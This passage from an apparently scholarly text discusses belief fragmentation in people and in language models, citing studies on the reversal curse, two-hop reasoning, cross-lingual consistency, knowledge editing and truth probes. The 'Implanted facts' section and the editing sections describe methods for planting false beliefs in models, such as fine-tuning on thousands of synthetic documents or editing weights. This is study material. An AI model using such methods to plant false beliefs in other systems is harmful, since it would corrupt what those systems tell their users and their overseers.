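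A third possibility is that some participants don't believe the correction, which would remove the puzzle in their case. O'Rear and Radvansky (2020), in *Failure to accept retractions*, found that many people did not believe it, and that this contributed to the effect. A reader who thinks the second message is mistaken, or that the warehouse owner had the paint removed from the record, still believes there was paint in the closet and reasons accordingly. She isn't failing to combine two beliefs, but researchers who ask only whether people remember the correction would wrongly count her as fragmented.

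The average effect is also small. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. Corrections did not completely remove the influence of the original claim, but the remaining correlation was only about 0.05 in size. This is an average over many kinds of claim and correction, so the effect could still be much stronger in stories like the warehouse fire.

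Even so, the warehouse fire story shows that the criteria can group the same two beliefs differently. Format and place of learning would put the claim and the correction in the same fragment, since people read both as sentences in one sitting. Joint use would often put them in different fragments. Access would do so only if the failure was in retrieval, and the available tests have not cleanly isolated that possibility.

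### One theory of force or many pieces

Researchers mostly agree about what people did in the experiments described so far, but disagree about why. In the dispute over naive physics, researchers disagree even about how consistent people's answers were.

In *The changing meanings of force*, Christos Ioannides and Stella Vosniadou (2002) interviewed 105 children in Greece, from kindergarten to ninth grade. They showed the children drawings of objects such as stones, some at rest and some moving, and asked whether there was a force on each one and why. They then tried to match each child's answers to one of a small number of meanings of "force", such as a property of big or heavy things, or something an object acquires when it is set in motion. They matched nearly 90 percent of the children to one of these meanings, and concluded that children's ideas about force form a fairly coherent theory,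 which changes as they grow older.

Andrea diSessa, Nicole Gillespie and Jennifer Esterly (2004) reached the opposite conclusion in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*. They interviewed students in the United States using similar questions and could fit far fewer of them to any of the meanings. When they added new situations, the answers varied even more. diSessa had long argued that naive physics consists of many small pieces of intuitive knowledge, such as the idea that more effort produces a greater result, and that people apply different pieces in different situations.

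How researchers classify answers matters here. Suppose a girl says that there is a force on a heavy stone because it is heavy, no force on a resting balloon because it is light, and a force on a thrown ball because it is moving. A researcher with a category for "force belongs to heavy things and to moving things" can say that she applied one theory three times. Another researcher might say that she has one idea about weight and another about motion, and that the drawing determines which she uses. Both descriptions fit her answers. If she then said that there was a force on a balloon because someone was pushing it, the first researcher could add a category for that too, which would make the claim that she has a single theory harder to refute.

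Differences between the two groups of students might also explain the disagreement. Douglas Clark, Cynthia D'Angelo and Sharon Schleigh (2011) examined both possibilities in *Comparison of Students' Knowledge Structure Coherence and Understanding of Force in the Philippines, Turkey, China, Mexico, and the United States*. They interviewed 201 students and applied coding schemes based on both earlier studies. They found some differences between countries, but overall their results fitted the view that knowledge of force comes in pieces better than the view that it forms a single theory.

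That is some evidence against Ioannides and Vosniadou, but we can't infer from it how many belief fragments the students had. The studies measure how consistent a student's answers are from one drawing to the next. A student might keep several inconsistent ideas in one store and be able to use any of them at any time, while another might give perfectly consistent answers from separate copies of one idea. To connect the dispute with fragments, a researcher would have to show that a student who used one idea for the stone could not readily apply it to the balloon, for example by reminding her of her first answer and seeing whether she noticed a conflict.

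### Memory between identities

Dissociative identity disorder seems at first to be the clearest human case of separate fragments. A person with this diagnosis experiences two or more distinct identities, and in one identity she may report no memory of what she did or learned in another. If these reports accurately reflect what she can access, her memories divide along lines she can describe.

Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Interidentity amnesia for neutral, episodic information in dissociative identity disorder*. They studied 31 patients with the disorder, 25 ordinary controls and 25 people who simulated amnesia between identities. Each patient learned one list of words in one identity, then another in a second identity that was supposed to have no knowledge of the first. Some words on the two lists came from the same categories. In people with ordinary memory, learning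 one list interferes with recalling the other, so the researchers could look for traces of the first list without asking about it. They also tested whether patients recognized the words.

Twenty-one of the patients reported that in the second identity they had no memory of learning the first list. But the patients' recall and recognition scores did not differ from those of the ordinary controls, which suggests that information from the first list had carried over to the second identity.

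Word lists are emotionally neutral, and a patient's amnesia might apply only to more personal memories. Huntjens, Bruno Verschuere and Richard McNally therefore used details from patients' own lives in *Inter-identity autobiographical amnesia in patients with dissociative identity disorder* (2012). They gave a concealed information task to 11 patients, each in an identity that reported amnesia for these details, and to controls and simulators. In this task, people respond to a series of items as fast as they can, and a slower response to one item can reveal that they recognize it. The patients' response times indicated that they recognized details they said they did not know in that identity.

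The patients may not have been lying, since a person can sincerely report that she remembers nothing while something she learned still affects how quickly she responds. The researchers recommended describing the amnesia in the disorder as subjective. The second study had only 11 patients, so it is also unclear how widely its result applies.

The number of fragments depends on how we measure availability. If information is available to a patient only when she can report it, the first list is available in one identity but not the other, and there is a boundary between them. If it is available whenever it can affect her performance, the list is available in both identities, and there is no boundary. An access table can include both measures, with rows for "asked what she remembers" and "responding as fast as she can" in each identity. The first list would then be missing from only one of the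 four rows. Whether that makes one fragment or more depends on whether we count by rows or by profiles, as it did with Jack's memories of his neighbor, and we can't make that choice from the patients' scores.

The choice of measure matters because the patients recognized words they did not report remembering, and the first list interfered with the second. The stability test requires report, recognition and interference to put the boundary in the same place. In the experiments with colored figures, a minority of people came close to meeting this requirement for a single task, since color determined their answers across the whole range of figures. In other cases, the boundaries moved or weakened when researchers changed the form of the test, the amount of practice, the load on working memory or the scheme for coding answers. The information people use depends on context in ways that an experimenter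 can measure and often predict. So far, this evidence supports definite boundaries within particular tasks and for particular people, but not a single division of everything that a person believes.

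## Language models tested by what they answer and combine

A psychologist can't control everything a volunteer learned before an experiment, and asking the volunteer a question may change how they answer it next time. Both problems are smaller with language models. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine these predictions. The weights normally stay the same while people use the model, so a researcher can ask it the same question in a hundred fresh conversations. She can also fine-tune the model (train it further on texts she chooses) to teach it invented facts that it can't have encountered before.

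### An access table for a model

An access table for a language model would list, for each type of prompt, the information available to the model when it answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) came close to making such a table in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and wrote ten questions about each. They asked 13 models every question eight times, and a model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

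A model that could get from the band to the club but not back would have these rows, among others:

| Type of prompt | Information available |
|---|---|
| The Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the club's name | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |
| A question that names the band and asks for the club | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |
| A question that names the club and asks for the band | Nothing relevant |
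| The same question with four bands to choose from | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |

Calderon and colleagues say a model "encodes" a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that supply the original passage. It "knows" the fact if it passes all four questions that supply neither the passage nor a choice of answers. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But when they had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, they failed at least one of the four questions for roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. How much information a model seems to have therefore depends heavily on whether we require it to pass one test or all of them.

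A model can pass or fail each of ten questions, so there are 1,024 possible access profiles. Calderon and colleagues sort facts into only five categories, which suits their aim of finding out whether errors come from missing knowledge or failed recall. But these categories are not fragments, because two facts may fall into the same category even if no prompt makes both available. For example, a fact that the model can't produce from the band's name and one that it can't produce from the club's name may both count as recall failures.

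Their results do help with the choice of rows. They wrote each question in two ways, one close to Wikipedia's wording and one more natural, and found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. A theorist could therefore put both wordings in one row and lose very little. She would still need separate rows for forward and reverse questions, because nearly all the models did worse on reverse questions, which ask for whichever name came first in the source.

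These results don't settle where to stop adding rows. There could be rows for questions in Welsh, questions in verse, and questions at the end of a long conversation about football. Filling in rows is cheap, since testing a leading model on all 2,150 facts costs about $500. A theorist can therefore collect far more data than she could get from Jack about his neighbor, but she still has to decide which differences matter.

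She also has to decide how often a model must succeed, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose it gives the right answer on 3 percent of attempts. By the majority rule, the fact is unavailable. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, instead ask whether at least one of up to 100 attempts is right. By that rule the same fact is very likely to count as available, since

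1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Each conversation runs on a separate instance of the model, and what an instance has read or written so far can change its later answers, so it may not be obvious whether the table belongs to the model or to each instance. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares instances that began with the same context and then wrote different reasoning. An observer could usually still predict one instance's answers to some extent from evidence about another. That is a reason to give the model a single table and to treat the earlier text in a conversation as part of the elicitation condition.

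### The reversal curse

Jack can get from his neighbor's name to her apartment number, but not from the number to her name. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found a more extreme version of this in language models. They invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, on short sentences about them. For 30 of the facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. The model saw 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used for that fact.

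Berglund and colleagues then asked the largest version of GPT-3 about the first two groups, using new wordings:

| Order in training | Correct when the question kept that order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the prompt described the director of the film, the model gave Daphne Barrington's name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Patients with dissociative identity disorder, by contrast, still recognized words that they reported no memory of learning.

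The researchers also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. When they asked it to name the child of each parent it had identified, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name him when asked for her son. GPT-4's training may have discouraged it from giving out information about private people, but models without that training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

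Models can easily reverse the sentence about Daphne Barrington when it is in the prompt, so they don't lack the necessary logic. The usual explanation, given in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), is that training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A but doesn't directly reward it for predicting A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a stronger result under simplifying assumptions: after training in one direction only, the part of the weights that would have to hold the reverse association contains nothing.

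Experiments support this account. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that the failure comes from word order rather than difficulty with pairs of relations such as "parent of" and "child of". Models that saw facts in both orders during training became almost equally accurate in both directions.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training that hides words anywhere in a sentence and has the model fill them in. In one test on invented celebrities, this raised one model's accuracy on reverse questions from near zero to 45 percent, and another model trained by a similar method reached 86 percent. When the researchers never hid the name that a reverse question would ask for, accuracy fell back to zero. The models learned to go from B to A only if their training had sometimes required them to produce A.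 The researchers also found signs inside the models that the two directions were stored separately. If so, a model that can answer in both directions has stored two items for what we would naturally count as one fact.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) calls such models' knowledge "fragmented". It conjectures that a model represents the same person one way as the subject of a sentence and another way as the answer to be predicted, and fails to connect the two. Such a split would be more like having two mental files on Václav Havel than like having Lewis's two maps, because it divides information about one individual by grammatical role.

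The effect is smaller for real facts in recent models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could recall 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded when asked directly and 74 percent when asked in reverse. This doesn't measure progress since 2023, though, because other texts on the internet may state a fact from Wikipedia in either order, whereas each invented fact in the main test had appeared in only one order.

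When models could choose from a list of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But the same result would be expected if models stored the association in only one direction. With Oasis among the options, a model can recall the Boardwalk from Oasis, the direction it learned, and check the club against the question. Similarly, Jack could pick out Beatrice Ogden from a list of four names by recalling each person's apartment.

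### Two facts and one answer

A researcher can test whether a model uses two facts jointly by asking a two-hop question, such as where someone's spouse was born, in which one fact identifies the subject of the next. If the people are real, the model may have already seen the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), a revision of *The Two-Hop Curse*, avoided this problem by using invented people.

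They created 693 sets of three names, such as Russ, his wife Hay, and Showing, the city where Hay was born. Training then went as follows.

1. The model learned both facts in every set, each from its own documents and in 30 paraphrases.
2. For 450 of the sets, it also learned to answer the two-hop question, sometimes immediately and sometimes after writing out the intermediate step.
3. For the other 243, it never saw the two-hop question. The researchers used these sets for the test.

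All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the individual facts. They usually gave the right city if they first wrote that Russ was married to Hay, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. In the two models whose answer probabilities the researchers could measure, the right city was also no more probable than a city taken from another question.

By the access criterion, the two facts go together, since a suitable question elicits either one. By joint use, they go together only if the model may write something down first. Further experiments, with Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, changed where the facts came from:

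| Where the two facts appeared | Two-hop questions answered immediately |
|---|---|
| In separate documents during fine-tuning | At chance |
| In the same document during fine-tuning | Above chance |
| Both in the prompt, among ten other sets | Above chance |
| One in fine-tuning and one in the model's original training | About 20% correct |

In the last row, the model had to combine a new fact, such as an invented woman's favorite programming language, with one it had already learned, such as who created that language. It could recall nearly all of the new facts and answer about 65 percent of questions about the old ones. Combining them perfectly would therefore have given a score of about 65 percent, but the model scored roughly a third of that.

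The second row seems to fit Bendaña and Mandelbaum's view that people file what they learn by place, with a document as the place, but fragments aren't the only possible explanation. Balesni and colleagues point out that if Russ, Hay and Showing all appear in one document in that order, the model can learn to go straight from Russ to Showing, using a third association instead of combining the first two. The last row also counts against giving each document its own fragment, because those facts came from completely different texts and the model still sometimes combined them.

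*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) uses "fragmentation" for failures of this general kind. It describes an experiment in which models learned stories in separate segments and then did much worse on questions about a whole story. Larger models did better but still had trouble. "Fragmentation" here refers to poor integration, not to the number of parts a model's information has.

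During training, a model can also lose the ability to combine two facts while still recalling each one. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built small models that pass their results through the same layers more than once. Two of the three versions answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. When such models were trained to predict every word, as language models normally are, their accuracy rose and then declined, though they could still recall both facts. If two facts are in the same fragment because a model can combine them immediately, then pairs of facts joined the same fragment during training and later separated.

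Language models don't always combine facts, even when the facts are in the same prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with a prompt of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last was the question. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The models tested had up to 8 billion weights, and only the largest transformers (the standard design for language models) did better than guessing, at about 50 percent. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also included 500 tokens of background text. Much larger models may well do better.

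### How much computation to allow

A transformer produces each token in a forward pass, which is a fixed sequence of calculations. If it has to answer immediately, it can take few intermediate steps. If it writes out its reasoning first, it runs another pass for each new token and can use what it has already written. The model's beliefs about Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace are therefore in separate fragments if it must answer in one pass, but in the same fragment if it may write a sentence first.

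The same is true of recalling a single fact. Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Flash on factual questions that mostly needed no combination. They replaced its written reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The filler contained no information, but accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the model seems to have used the additional computation. Real reasoning helped more than filler, largely because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the answer. Calderon and colleagues also found that written reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that recent reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

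A theorist applying the joint-use criterion to people had to choose how many seconds "at once" allows, but for a model she can state the limit exactly, as a number of tokens before the answer. This makes the criterion more precise but no less arbitrary, because there is no better reason to choose 50 tokens than 100. A longer limit never makes two beliefs harder for a person to combine, since someone who has a minute can still answer after a second. But when Gekhman and colleagues made the filler longer than about 2,000 tokens, the model's recall on one set of questions got worse. A theorist who fixes the exact amount of filler, rather than a maximum, could therefore find that a fact becomes available and then unavailable again as she increases that amount.

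Models differ in how many internal steps they complete before they answer. This weakens the case for treating a single pass as the natural limit, even though the model's design sets that limit and the theorist doesn't. Zhang and Chen's models repeat their layers within one pass, and *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports a method of adding internal steps that brings accuracy on two-hop questions close to that of written reasoning. Under a one-pass limit, two models that hold the same facts and differ only in how many steps they complete would have different numbers of fragments, much as Paul and Hanna would if the test were looking four moves ahead in chess. The limit would also sometimes put two sentences from the same short prompt in different fragments.

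The wording of a request can change how much reasoning a model does. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to reason don't, by default, use their reasoning as well as they could when recalling facts, and that telling them to think step by step can improve their recall. The access table therefore needs either a row for that instruction or a rule for ignoring it.

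### The same question in another language

A model may give a fact in English and fail to give it in Bulgarian. If the model stored its information separately for each language, this would be a clear boundary between fragments. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) assembled 60,000 facts in 12 languages to study models that contain far more information than they can express outside English. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that larger models were more accurate overall, but several with over 20 billion weights still varied noticeably between languages.

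Some of this variation is only noise. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) notes that a model's answers also vary when someone repeats a question in the same language, especially a language with little training data. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering correctly in each of *n* languages, and that its errors are independent. The probability that it is right in some languages and wrong in others is

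1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.9 and 12 languages, the model would give mixed results for about 72% of the facts, even though every fact was equally available in every language. To find a boundary, a researcher has to ask each question repeatedly and check whether answers differ more between languages than within them. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) took 20 answers per fact from each of four models, compared how often each answer appeared, and concluded that the models were systematically unstable across languages.

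A model that is wrong about a claim in both English and German still agrees with itself, so *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes only the claims that a model judges correctly in English and measures what share it also judges correctly in another language. The result can depend on which language comes first. If a model could judge correctly in English nearly every claim it judged correctly in German, but not the reverse, the share would be high starting from German and low starting from English. The same-fragment relation has to be symmetric, so a theorist would need a further rule to combine the two numbers into one.

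Some languages also seem to be more separate than others. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found that consistency depends on language family and script, among other things. A theorist might therefore count two related languages as one fragment or two, depending on how much consistency she required. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models rarely give consistent answers about something unless they connect its names in the two languages, and that prompts that help them connect the names make their answers more consistent. When a model doesn't connect the names, it may still store the fact in a form both languages share, but fail to retrieve it when given the foreign name.

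Von Rad and colleagues tried several kinds of further training. The gains from the kind that improved consistency most did not carry over to questions that the model had to answer in its own words. Whether training removes a boundary may therefore depend on the form of the test. The form of the test also mattered for the divers, who recalled fewer words after changing places but recognized just as many.

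Ki, Zhang and Cucerzan (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models documents from different language editions of Wikipedia. If only one document contained the answer, the models generally used it, whatever language the question was in. If the documents disagreed, the models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. Both accounts are available by the access criterion, but they are separate by co-activation, because each guides answers in its own language. This resembles Lewis's two maps, though the models may only be settling conflicts in favor of the question's language, since someone who asks in French may want the French account.

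### Implanted facts

Researchers can also give a model a false belief by fine-tuning it, then test which of its other answers the belief affects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*. For one of them, they had another model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents from a world where people bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages.

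The researchers tested in three ways whether the false fact affected related answers. They gave the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They asked about consequences, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery, without mentioning the temperature. They also asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they get. In all three tests, the model generally answered in line with the implanted beliefs, except for the most implausible ones. For example, a false law of gravity affected the model's answer about the chances of finding planets around other stars.

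This is better evidence of joint use than a correct answer to a direct question, because the model had to combine the implanted fact with others it already had. The variety of the documents seems to matter, since fine-tuning on many kinds of document spread a belief further than fine-tuning on paraphrases of one description. Balesni and colleagues used paraphrases, which might partly explain why their models didn't combine the facts, though they also tested much stricter questions.

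The clearest case of divided behavior involves the false law of gravity, which the model used to solve physics problems but could identify as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The co-activation criterion would put the true and false laws in different fragments. Egan's Ron, who plays expert chess but gives terrible advice, is divided in a similar way. The request to find errors can't alone explain the result, even though it implies that there are some, because the same request usually failed to make models reject more plausible implanted facts, such as the baking temperature. What the model had already learned about physics must also have played a part.

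A convincing prompt spread a false fact to related questions about as well as fine-tuning did, but the model often abandoned the fact when another model argued against it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training models to treat facts in a prompt as true in order to fix this. The training worked better than a simple prompt, but the facts still held up less well in an argument than those implanted by fine-tuning on documents. A model can use two facts together in the same tasks but respond differently when someone challenges each one. Beliefs in the same fragment would more plausibly hold or give way together, so a theorist who looked only at whether a model uses facts together might put a prompted fact in the wrong fragment.

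A model's actions may also differ from its answers. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures a model's beliefs by what it states and by which actions it chooses when given software tools. For the co-activation criterion, the actions matter at least as much as the statements, because a fact that a model states but never acts on guides only what it says.

### Fragments, one-way storage or weak retrieval

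These failures could have three causes. The model might keep information in separate stores that it can't easily use together. It might have stored an association in only one direction. Or it might have a single store but have difficulty retrieving some facts from it.

One-way storage seems the best explanation of the results for the invented celebrities, because the right name was no more probable than a random one and training in the missing direction fixed the problem. Weak retrieval is more plausible for obscure facts from Wikipedia. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited. But it could directly recall only 63.3 percent of the encoded facts in the first group and 84.6 percent in the second, and written reasoning narrowed the gap. The two-hop failures are harder to classify. Balesni and colleagues suggest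 that a model represents Hay differently when she is the answer to a question than when she is its subject, so the second step can't use the result of the first, which would be a problem of format. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work that fits this explanation, in which models had internally identified the person in the middle but often didn't use the result.

A researcher could rerun the same-document experiment with Hay's birthplace before Russ's marriage in every document. Since models learn to predict only what comes later, this order should prevent them from learning a shortcut straight from Russ to Showing. If they could still answer immediately when the facts shared a document, and not otherwise, that would support the idea that facts learned together are stored together. If the advantage disappeared, the shortcut probably explains the original result.

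A larger experiment could test all three explanations. Suppose a researcher invents two newsletters and a few hundred facts, and fine-tunes a model on documents that each state one fact from one newsletter. Half of the facts appear in both orders and half in only one, and some appear much more often than others. She then asks about each fact with no help, with a reminder of its newsletter, with an irrelevant reminder of the same length, and with filler. Finally, she asks two-hop questions that use facts from one newsletter or from both. The explanations make different predictions:

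| Test | Separate fragments | One-way storage | Weak retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts fail | Those from the newsletter the prompt doesn't suggest | Those whose order the question reverses | Those that appeared rarely |
| Reminder of the right newsletter | Helps much more than an irrelevant one | Makes little difference | Helps about as much as any other relevant hint |
| Filler before the answer | Helps less than the right reminder | Makes little difference | Helps |
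| Two-hop questions | Easier within a newsletter than between them | Depends on the order of each fact | Depends on how common each fact is |

More than one explanation could be true of the same model, which is why the design varies order and frequency separately from the newsletter.

The researcher should also give the model new evidence, because matching answers can hide differences in how it learns. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares models that read a record of 64 observations with models that read only a summary of the totals. An ideal reasoner would hold the same belief equally strongly after reading either one. Some of the models gave the summary up to five times as much weight as the record when weighing it against new evidence. To test for fragments, the researcher could teach one fact through both newsletters and then correct it in only one of them. If each newsletter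 had its own fragment, the model should keep giving the old answer whenever the prompt suggested the uncorrected newsletter. If the model had a single store and didn't track where it had learned the fact, the correction should affect both answers equally.

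## Looking for fragments inside a neural network

The newsletter experiment would study a model through its answers. A researcher with a copy of the model can also read every weight, record every intermediate number the model computes, and change any of them to see what difference it makes. If storage or format ever divides beliefs into definite fragments, it should do so in a neural network.

### Many facts in the same weights

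The difficulty is that a network doesn't keep each fact in a place of its own. Training adjusts the same weights again and again for different texts, so one weight helps to produce many answers. An imaginary network with only four weights shows how this can work. It takes in two numbers, *x* and *y*, and gives out two numbers:

first output = 3*x* + *y*

second output = 3*x* − *y*

Suppose the input (1, 1) stands for Paris and (1, −1) for Rome, while the output (4, 2) stands for France and (2, 4) for Italy. The network then maps each city to the right country, and all four weights contribute to both answers.

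If the outputs change to 5*x* − *y* and *x* + *y*, Paris still gives (4, 2), but Rome gives (6, 0), which we can let stand for Spain. This changes all four weights but only one of the two facts.

The network stored the two facts together in the sense that both depend on the same weights, but not in the sense that changing one changes the other. For a third city with the input (1, 0), whether the facts are stored together is a matter of degree, because its output moves from (3, 3) to (5, 1), half as far as Rome's.

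### Locating a fact and changing it

A language model has a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers it receives from the layer below. Causal tracing is a common way to find out which layers hold a fact.

1. The researcher gives the model the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", and it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. She adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
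3. She runs the noisy version again, but restores the original numbers at one word and a few neighboring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more those numbers had to do with Seattle.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating a fact in a model shows where to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. They replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a single layer, and repeated this at different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

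Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that the standard methods edit. But edits worked at almost every layer tested. The average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and more than 96 percent at the others, except the last. At layer 6, edits were very slightly less successful for facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

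Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percent. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Similarly, a note pinned beside an office door could change what the clerk wrote to a customer, whichever cabinet held the customer's letters.

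Suppose tracing locates a fact about Seattle at layer 2 and one about Madrid at layer 18, but a researcher could edit both at layer 6. Hase and colleagues conclude that researchers answer different questions when they trace a fact and when they edit it, so a theorist who appeals to storage has to choose between them. They used short factual prompts and models no larger than GPT-J, and much larger models might behave differently.

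### What follows from an edit

Someone who learns that her friend has moved to Lisbon will usually also conclude that he now lives in Portugal. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes RippleEdits as the first systematic test of this.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains several of the tests using the example of a model edited to name a different sibling for the musician Prince. The model should also give the new answer when asked about Prince Roger Nelson or the founder of Paisley Park Records. If asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, it should give the new sibling's profession. It should still name the same person as Prince's mother.

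*SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editing method of that name, reports results for 100 edits about well-known subjects:

| Kind of question, with an example | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject: Prince Roger Nelson's sibling | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| A fact about the new answer: the profession of Prince's sibling | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| A description that leads to the subject: the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0% | 0% | 0% |
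| A logical consequence: the new sibling's own sibling | 21% | 26% | 19% |

The first and third rows have the same correct answer. Two of the methods always gave it when the question used another of the subject's names, but never when the model had to work out whom the question was about. By the joint-use criterion, the edited fact shares a fragment with some facts about the new sibling but not with the fact about the record label. This resembles the failures on two-hop questions.

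The scores should be read with some caution. *PropMEND* (2025) warns that a model can get some questions of this kind right just by copying the edited answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that a version of MEMIT often failed when a name was several tokens long, so MEMIT's low scores may partly reflect edits that failed from the start. That paper made 100 edits but could compare two versions of its method on logical consequences for only nine facts in one model and eight in another, and it draws no strong conclusion.

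Old facts can also survive an edit. *ThinkEval* (2025) counts an edit as incomplete if someone can reconstruct the original fact by asking about connected ones. For the fact that Harry Potter went to Hogwarts, it assembled 100 chains of questions that lead from him to the school. Changing only the direct answer would leave most of these chains unchanged.

More recent methods do better by editing neighboring facts too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits a fact together with the others that have to change along a chain of reasoning. On 200 cases with Llama 3 8B, its average score was 9.4 percent higher than the best earlier method's, and the advantage grew from 6.3 percent on two-step questions to 15.8 percent on four-step ones. But the researchers specified which other facts to change, so the result doesn't show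 that an edit to one fact spreads to the rest by itself.

These failures don't reliably show which of the model's beliefs belong to the same fragment. An editing method makes a change that produces the new answer to a particular question, and that change may bypass the old fact's connections. False facts spread much further when researchers implanted them with thousands of varied documents. The poor results could therefore come from the way the new fact entered the model, even if the old one was well connected. They could also come from duplicate storage. If the model had stored "Prince's sibling is X" and "X's sibling is Prince" separately, editing the first would leave the second unchanged.

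### Directions for truth

A model's facts might share a common format even if they aren't stored in separate places. While a model reads a statement, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a direction in this space that separates true statements from false ones. If the same direction worked for every topic and kind of sentence, that would suggest that the model represents truth in the same way throughout.

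Early probes learned from affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and then failed on sentences containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. They used statements on six topics and approximated the activations for each statement by

*a* ≈ *μ* + *τ***g** + *τp***h**.

Here *μ* is the average for the topic, *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction **g** points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The direction **h** points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

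A probe that has seen only affirmative sentences will point roughly along **g** + **h**. In negated sentences, the difference between true and false is 2(**g** − **h**), and along the probe's direction this comes to

2(**g** − **h**) · (**g** + **h**) = 2(|**g**|² − |**h**|²).

So if **h** is longer than **g**, the probe ranks false negated sentences above true ones. When Bürger and colleagues estimated **g** separately from **h**, their classifier was about 94 percent accurate on topics outside its training data, and only a few percentage points less accurate on German translations than on English sentences.

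Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of a similar model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In the early layers **h** dominated, and probes trained on affirmative sentences got negated ones almost exactly backward. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions were about equally important. By the middle layers **g** dominated, and the probes worked for both kinds of sentence. Whether a model has one format for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" therefore depends on which layer we inspect.

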